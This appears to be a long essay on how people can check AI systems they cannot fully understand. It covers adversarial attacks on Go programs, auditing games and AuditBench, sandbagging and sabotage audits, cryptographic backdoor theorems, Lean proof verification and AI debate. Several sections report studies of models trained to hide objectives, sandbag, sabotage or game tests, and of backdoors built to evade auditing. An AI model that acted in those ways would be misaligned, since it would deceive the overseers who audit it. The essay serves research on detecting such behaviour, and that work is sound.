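One member of the team, a Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, normally a hopeless handicap. Other people used the same attack on other leading programs. They all understood that these programs misjudge large rings, and did not need to know how KataGo evaluates a position.

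### Finding a fault is easier than fixing it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new version that used very little search. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 steps of search, using a slightly different ring.

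In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which by then had been running for much longer. A new ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Another adversary exploited an unrelated fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 steps per move.

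For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program. The new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

The third defence tested an explanation of the fault. KataGo uses a type of network that builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that the network had learned a local way of telling whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. It still lost 78 per cent of its games against a ring attack, so the network type was not the cause. They now suspect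 that the cause is training a program only against itself.

In these experiments, defending against one known attack was easy. But the defended programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings rather than the general idea, which people can easily explain to a novice. Because the developers didn't know why the fault arose, they couldn't tell whether they had removed it or only fixed the known examples. The road authority will be in the same position if it adds a few hundred cable bridges to its training data. The engineer's invented bridge may move to the top of the list while one with a slightly different cable stays at the bottom.

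In the Go search, the rules also scored every game automatically, an advantage most searches lack. The adversary could therefore try enormous numbers of moves without anyone having a theory about KataGo's weaknesses. Invented bridges can't be scored automatically, so an engineer has to look at each one and decide whether its rank is absurd.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Suppose the engineers search for a month and find no failure. According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Testing the system only on ordinary concrete bridges, for example, is not a severe test of whether it handles cable bridges.

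The detection rate puts a number on this. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the system has a serious fault, and d the chance that the audit would find the fault if there is one. Suppose for now that the audit never raises a false alarm. Then Bayes' theorem gives

P(fault | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 20 per cent, imagine 1,000 systems, of which 200 have a fault:

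| Detection rate | Faults found | Faults missed | Clean audits | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 980 | 18% |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| 95% | 190 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

The weakest audit barely changes the chief engineer's estimate of how likely the fault is, though its report may read just like the strongest one's. Mayo, who objects to using prior probabilities in this way, would use only the detection rate. But the chief engineer has to make a decision, and a detection rate alone isn't enough to work out how likely the fault is.

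The engineers cannot work out d by looking at the bridge system, because they don't know what faults it has, but they can plant faults in copies of it. The authority could train ten copies, secretly make five of them rank some type of bridge last, and ask the auditors which copies are faulty and how. AI safety researchers do this with language models and call it an auditing game.

### The hidden-objective game

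*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al.) describes an auditing game that Anthropic, an AI company, ran in 2025. Four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective, which concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the researchers planted the objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the quirks and to conceal this.

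Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. This is a direct comparison of behavioural and internal evidence, but one failed team is weak evidence. The result also doesn't show whether the successful teams needed the weights or just the training data, since they had both.

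Later experiments with AI auditors help to separate the two. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with tools for both kinds of access won the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one tool for reading the model's internals helped those agents only when the tool had also been trained on the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching the data. But their own agents, using a newer tool that turns internal states into text, sometimes found the objective without any access to the training data.

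The newer tool did not significantly increase the number of quirks that the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen with the objective behind it. Auditors don't need that connection to refute the model, since one dangerous answer to a sick person is enough, but it helps them decide where to look next. An auditor who has noticed only the chocolate has no reason to test medical advice unless they also know about the list of quirks.

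### One audit, many detection rates

A single game gives at most a rough idea of d. To measure d properly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

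The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages, which the faulty model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading or altering the model's internals did worse than the best behavioural tools. One meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the altered models often described faults they did not have and the agent investigated them.

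The agent's success rate varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. Using conversation alone, the agent discovered in 60 of 64 runs that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals, but in only 17 that it agreed with users even when they were wrong. The agent rarely discovered that the model gave Anthropic researchers special treatment, and none of the internal tools helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation did help, because it then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test.

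How the researchers planted a fault mattered as much. When models were trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs. When they were trained on conversations with the stronger method, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. If we use these as detection rates with the same 20 per cent prior, a clean audit leaves a 3 per cent chance of a fault in the first case and 16 per cent in the second. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor says which faults it applies to.

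Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why agents failed despite having good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only to the known tests. An internal tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The hard part was coming up with the right guess, which would have been easy to check. Where no rule scores the outcomes, such guesses are the main thing a searcher still has to supply. A searcher can make them without understanding the principle, but needs some idea of how it might be bad.

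### False alarms and small numbers

The agent in AuditBench always made ten guesses, so it never reported that a model was clean, and all 56 models had a planted fault. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often an audit condemns a sound model. In general, if an audit raises a false alarm for a fraction f of sound systems, the formula becomes

P(fault | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

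If an audit flags 60 per cent of faulty systems and 30 per cent of sound ones, a system that passes has a 12.5 per cent chance of a fault instead of 9 per cent. Alarms are also less reliable, because only one in three indicates a real fault.

False alarms can be much more common than that. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five language models and a team of auditors had to say which were sandbagging, that is, performing below their real ability in tests. Two were, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious. After 160 hours without being allowed to train the models, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and had cleared the other sandbagger. When training was allowed, they still classified only two of the five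 correctly.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Only one saboteur was identifiable from the agent's summaries and scores alone. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when the agent summarised about 2,100 transcripts. The human found it by reading the most suspicious ones.

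Catching three faults out of three is compatible with a detection rate far below 100 per cent. An audit that detects only 37 per cent of faults would still catch three out of three independent faults 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With a detection rate that low, a clean audit would lower a 20 per cent chance of a fault only to 14 per cent. The saboteurs were also easy targets, since nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models over two games, say they cannot estimate detection rates.

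### Faults that no output test can find

More testing would not reveal some planted faults. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. They prove that a dishonest company could keep a hidden way of changing any decision by slightly altering the application. Someone able to query both the altered program and an honest original could not find, with any feasible amount of computing, a single input on which they differ. For certain simple types of model, even inspecting all the weights and training data would not reveal the alteration.

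The proofs rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Under those assumptions, d is practically zero, so a clean audit gives no evidence about whether the model has faults of this kind. A buyer could instead check how the company trained the model, including the random numbers it used, or add noise to each input to try to disrupt the hidden mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the noise works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the planted alterations are.

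The theorem is about a seller who sets out to deceive. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces faults this hard to find, and researchers found the ring fault in KataGo without examining its weights. The theorem does give the road authority a reason to care who trained the bridge system, as well as how well it did in tests.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A detection rate measured on planted faults is useful only if auditors would find natural faults about as often. Natural faults could be harder or easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour with a little extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, so natural faults that are spread more widely might be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models never reasoned about what they were doing, whereas a model that came to sandbag on its own might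 reason about it in writing, where auditors could read it. AuditBench gives another reason for caution. If the same 14 behaviours are far harder to find when researchers plant them differently, at least some of the planting methods must be a poor guide to natural faults.

Another problem is that people can only plant faults they can describe, and the faults of a principle nobody can state might not be describable. The known natural examples are mildly encouraging, since people grasped the ring fault easily once they had seen it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another natural fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Arabic. Anyone could see that this was wrong, but it was harder to find the cause, which was training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. However, people are bound to know more about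 faults that were easy to recognise, so these examples can't show how many others there are.

Auditors can get some evidence from natural faults directly, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search the bridge system separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 6 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found 40 per cent of the second team's faults, which suggests that it detects about 40 per cent of all faults and that there are about 50 in total. Together the teams have found 29, so about 21 remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but they usually aren't, because a fault that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other. The true detection rate is probably lower. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that neither team would recognise as a failure.

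## Checking a claim without following the argument for it

People can use track records and fault searches to judge the bridge system as a whole. They can also judge some claims one at a time, and then the system's overall reliability hardly matters. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, without knowing how the program found them or how often it has been wrong.

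Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes the prime numbers:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2

The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in one line, but the proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it, and no comments. Alpöge released no readable version and admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification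 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody could explain it from end to end.

### What the checker does and what it leaves to people

A formal proof spells out every step, including the ones mathematicians would normally skip as obvious. Each step must follow one of a small, fixed set of logical rules. Under one such rule, B follows from A and "A implies B". Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

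This relieves people of one job, judging whether the steps follow. Claude must have had some learned sense of which steps were worth trying. Nobody can state that principle, but people don't need to evaluate it, because a bad hunch would only have led to a step that the kernel rejects.

The other jobs remain. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set them out as four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the Riemann proof:

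1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people believe the code proves?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof get through by exploiting a fault in the kernel?

Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof, 13 million lines long, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave Buzzard access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So even a check that requires no understanding may depend on help from the company whose work is being checked. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code on their own and got the same result.

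To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis as it was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved this statement. The comparison was needed because the code could have redefined a term somewhere in its 17 million lines and proved something easier under the same name.

### Proving the wrong statement

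No program can settle the first question. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The formal statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

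That safeguard works only when the misstatement is false. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, constructed one that is true. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives less than zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, which was valid, but the statement it proved was nearly empty.

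Anyone who read that proof would have noticed that it gives the answer "3 and 3" every time. Following an argument is therefore also a way to check what it proves, and readers lose this check when they can't follow the proof. The loss is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof came out, experts had vetted it, and volunteers reread the definitions by hand. Maier adds that the proof also yields Robin's inequality, an older statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. That would be unlikely if the formal version were garbled.

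Other statements take far more reading. A recent Lean file needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard reports in a Xena post having met nobody who had carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its code could prove it.

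This makes sense for accidental slips, since a random mistake in a definition will usually make a theorem false and so unprovable. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, like the one in the Goldbach example. Training that rewards a system whenever a proof passes will tend to favour those mistakes. The Lean manual advises people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, regardless of anyone's intent.

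Sometimes the code proves less than a reader would assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it does, but readers can easily assume that a paper released with Lean code has been checked in Lean.

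People may also trust a written proof because Lean has accepted a different one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean usually counts as successful if Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. The theorem is then proved, but Lean has not checked the argument that people read, which is again the problem of faithful explanation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can guarantee faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve.

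### Checking the checker

A faulty kernel would make all this care worthless, and in July 2026 people learned that Lean's kernel had a fault. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. As Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and the disproof's code had put an invalid expression there. The same method could have "proved" any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

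The false disproof had also passed a version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, that was a week out of date. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault that let the invalid expression through. If two kernels each missed one false proof in a thousand, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. That calculation assumes that nobody is looking for a proof that both will miss. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault.

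Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under a human expert's close supervision. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and that the proof assumes ordinary set theory has no contradictions. Faults in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so it has also been translated into another programming language.

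Durán's regress, in which every explanation needs another to justify it, seems to apply here too, but it is less of a problem. A kernel is small enough for experts to read and attack, and one kernel checks every proof, so whatever people learn about it applies to all of them. The Riemann proof passed Lean's official kernel, con-leche, its translation and several others. People had to understand one statement and a few small programs instead of 17 million lines.

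### Wanting more than the truth

Some objections to the Riemann proof would remain even if everyone were certain that the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, so one mathematician can grasp the key ideas and pass them on to another. A proof also gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem that does not rest on testimony, because in principle the reader can check it alone, which nobody can do with Alpöge's code.

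The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and also that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The association published its statement about three hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their findings. Those findings largely resolve the doubt about correctness, but not the complaint about understanding.

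Philosophers have discussed a similar case since the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it and see that it is right. Tymoczko thought the new proof relied partly on something like an experiment. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem anyway.

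Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified but regards this as basically deferring to an authority. That seems fair, though Lean is an unusually good authority, since anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check. De Toffoli and Duede also grant that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own specialities.

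A proof that people can read can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

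The main loss is that mathematicians can't yet do much with the ideas in Alpöge's proof. The proof covers the zeta function and a related family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader families for which number theorists expect the same pattern. Someone who knew why the argument works might see how far it extends, but a kernel only checks whether the proof is valid.

Mathematicians may be able to recover the proof's ideas later. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an unreadable proof may have much shorter equivalents that use familiar concepts or new ones that remove repetition. Alpöge put the length of a prose version at 60,000 pages, Landymore reports, and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a time, so this proof may be opaque only for now.

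### Questioning a stronger prover

Lean requires the whole argument in formal language. In an interactive proof, a method computer scientists developed in the 1980s, a weak verifier instead questions a powerful prover and decides from the answers whether to accept a claim.

A standard illustration involves a colour-blind person and a friend who claims that two balls, alike in every other way, have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So the colour-blind person can confirm that the balls differ without seeing the difference. But the test doesn't show that they differ in colour, because a friend who had noticed a scratch on one of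 them would do just as well.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply this idea to a person questioning a language model. A good procedure needs two properties. Soundness means that the person will rarely accept a false claim, whatever the model answers. Completeness means that the person will usually accept a true claim if the model is honest. Traditional theory assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow for human error. They use three numbers:

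- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim is certain to fail only if the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which has a probability of at least c(1 − q). The worst case is that it passes otherwise. If the person accepts a claim only after n passed checks in a row, then

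chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ

Both figures fall as n grows. More checks protect better against false claims but also give a tired or careless person more chances to reject a true one. The model's honesty matters only for the second formula.

### When random checks help

Whether such a procedure is worth the trouble depends on q. Suppose the seller of the bridge system hands over a table of 50 repair dates and claims that all of them match the authority's records, when one is wrong. An engineer picks an entry at random, compares it with the records, and repeats this, sometimes drawing the same entry again. Each check misses the error with probability 49/50, or 0.98. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the engineer needs

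0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 149

Reading all 50 entries once would be quicker and would settle the matter. Even if the engineer never drew the same entry twice, sampling would take 48 checks. Zhang and colleagues work through a similar case, a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where the reviewer does each check correctly 90 per cent of the time. To accept the schedule with the same level of confidence, the reviewer needs 332 passed checks in a row, and is very unlikely to get through them without wrongly rejecting a good schedule.

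Random checks do badly here because the error sits in one place and most checks look elsewhere. They do much better when each check draws on every part of the claim. Rusins Freivalds found such a test in 1977 for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a computer claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The test goes as follows:

1. Pick a list t of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each.
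2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Reject the claim if the two answers differ.

With A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 5], where the semicolon separates the rows, the correct product is [4 10; 10 20]. If the computer reports [4 10; 10 21] and t is (1, 1), step 2 gives (14, 30) and step 3 gives (14, 31), which exposes the error. If t is (1, 0), both steps give (4, 10) and the test misses the error. The wrong number is in the second column, so the test catches it whenever the second coin gives a one, which is half the time.

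The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. Let D be the difference between the true product and C, and suppose it has a non-zero entry in row j and column k. Changing the kth coin from 0 to 1 changes the jth number in D times t by that entry. That number can therefore be zero for at most one of the two coin values, so each test catches a wrong product with probability at least 1/2. The chance that a wrong product passes five tests is at most 1/32, or about 3 per cent. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way to compute the product takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes about three million.

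Now let a person carry out the tests, doing each correctly 98 per cent of the time, with a computer that always answers properly (a = 1):

| Tests passed | Accepts a false claim, at most | Accepts a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

Human error barely weakens the protection against false claims, but it can lead the person to reject true ones. After ten tests, they may have rejected almost one correct product in five. Repeating a failed test before rejecting a claim would reduce these mistakes, but the formula would then have to account for the extra chance to pass that this gives false claims.

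Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds tests with multiplying the matrices out directly. Each method should accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. On their assumptions, the five tests meet both targets (3.3 and 91.1 per cent), but direct multiplication accepts too many false claims (up to 6.2 per cent). If they halve the mental effort they assume direct multiplication takes, it meets both targets too. The study had no human participants, so nobody knows yet which effort figure is realistic.

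Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the road authority could use Freivalds' test to help check that the seller's computer applied the agreed weights to a bridge's file. This would show that the seller followed the principle encoded in those weights, but not whether that principle concerns salt or distance from the depot.

Random checks can also catch errors in claims other than matrix products. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that people can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form, so that reading a few randomly chosen places exposes an error with a fixed probability. This method still requires a formal proof to start from.

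Questioning a model freely gives no such guarantee, because nobody knows how often the questions catch an error. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model defended an answer and a weaker one questioned it. Questioning helped only when the weaker model could tell good replies from bad ones. On a set of difficult science questions, it accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers and 101 of 151 right ones, not counting answers revised along the way. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones, which is worse than chance.

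### Checking a rule that a machine has learned

In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser (a co-author of the backdoor theorem described earlier), Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff extended interactive proofs to learned rules. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes their aim as letting a verifier check the results of an untrusted learner. They called this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning.

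Say that the seller offers the authority a ten-item checklist and claims that no other ten-item checklist would have a noticeably lower error rate. If L(h) is the error rate of checklist h, and H contains all such checklists, the claim is

L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε, where h′ ranges over H

and ε is a small margin. The authority can estimate L(h) by trying the checklist on a few hundred random bridges. The minimum is the hard part, because it depends on every checklist in H, including those that nobody has tried. Finding it is the original learning problem, which may take an enormous number of examples.

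In PAC verification, the seller does this work and then answers questions about it, and the verifier checks the answers against a small sample of its own. Goldwasser and the others proved that for some families of rules, checking takes far less data than learning the rule. In other cases the verifier needs only random examples, while the learner has to choose which cases to ask about. They also found a family for which checking takes almost as much data as learning. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Mutreja and Shafer later extended the approach to more general statistical algorithms.

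The verifier doesn't have to know why the checklist works, but someone has to choose H and the measure of error. The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the sample. If salt and distance from the depot always vary together in those cases, a rule based on either would pass. The known protocols also cover only fairly simple mathematical families, not systems with millions of weights like the bridge system.

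Other researchers train models to give answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) learns to produce answers and a weaker one (the verifier) learns to judge them. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, training the prover to write both correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong ones that would fool it. Zhang and colleagues report that the training made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But Kirchner and colleagues found that it also made the model better at misleading people, who became worse at spotting errors in the solutions written to deceive.

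A verifier that has learned from examples of deception may also fail against a kind that was not in those examples, much as KataGo did after learning to defend against one ring attack. Amit and colleagues avoid this with "self-proving models". People write the verifier and keep it fixed, so its protection against false answers holds for every prover. Training only improves the model's ability to convince the verifier. This works for problems where people know how to write such a verifier.

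### Judgements without a formal statement

The road authority could state some facts about its system in formal language. For example, it might ask for a proof that recording more corrosion never lowers a bridge's rank, other things being equal. An engineer can understand that statement without knowing what else affects the ranking, and a proof would rule out this fault for every possible bridge, which no amount of testing could do.

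The authority mainly wants to know whether the most urgent bridges come first. "Urgent" has no formal definition. It depends on how likely a bridge is to fail, how many people would be on it, whether its failure would cut off a village, and how to weigh these against each other. The engineers could write down a formula, but a proof that the system follows it would be only as useful as the formula itself. If they had known the right formula, they might not have needed the system. Zhang and colleagues accordingly limit their guarantees to claims with a definite truth value and exclude people's preferences, creative work and contested judgements.

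*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) offers a partial solution to this problem, as an alternative to having two AI systems argue against each other. It treats a large task as a computation that occasionally needs a person's judgement, such as which of two cracks looks worse. A single prover carries out the whole task, and an efficient program checks its work, with a person answering only a few of those questions. The person's answers define what is correct, so the method can confirm that a ranking of 4,000 bridges follows from the judgements an engineer would make about individual cracks, but not that those judgements would be correct. This limit matters for the bridge system, which is useful because it sometimes ranks bridges better than the engineers do.

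## Letting AI systems argue before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed another way to help a judge whose understanding is limited. Two equally able AI systems take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal is mainly a training method in which the winner gets the reward, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

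### From a large claim to a small one

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software:

1. One AI system writes a large change to a program and claims that it works.
2. A rival system objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The author goes through the function line by line and argues that the value is right.
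4. The rival picks one line, which calls a library (a ready-made piece of code), and says that the library doesn't behave that way.
5. The author cites the library's documentation.
6. The rival replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

A person can now look up the version number and settle the dispute without having read the rest of the program.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds of splitting produce a million claims, but a debate follows only one path down to one of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s logic gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a debate about it. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The theorem assumes that the debaters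 play optimally.

The hope behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If a large false claim is properly split into smaller claims, at least one of them is false too. The honest debater points to that one, and the liar has to defend it by splitting it again. This repeats until the false claim is small enough for the judge to recognise as false.

The judge therefore has to understand the last disputed claim and be able to tell whether each split was fair, meaning that the larger claim follows from the smaller ones. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could make only true statements and still mislead the judge about what followed from them, so they changed the rules to let opponents challenge the inference itself.

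Some researchers want more from debate than this. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will lead back to a context in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The judge in the software example doesn't have that full understanding. They know who was right about the version number, and they infer the rest from a capable rival's failure to find anything better to attack.

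### A mistake that neither side can find

That inference fails if the rival knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found no rule that prevented it, though they had blocked several other tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant halfway through, they let opponents question a saved copy of the debater that had made the original statement.

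The usual example is a number N, several hundred digits long, that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that N is prime and splits that claim into ten: N has no factor in the lowest tenth of the possible range, none in the next tenth, and so on.

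If N were 8,051, the honest debater would point to the range that contains the factor 83. With the huge N, it can determine that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If it guesses a range, the opponent splits that range into ten again. The small claim that reaches the judge is almost certainly true, so the liar wins.

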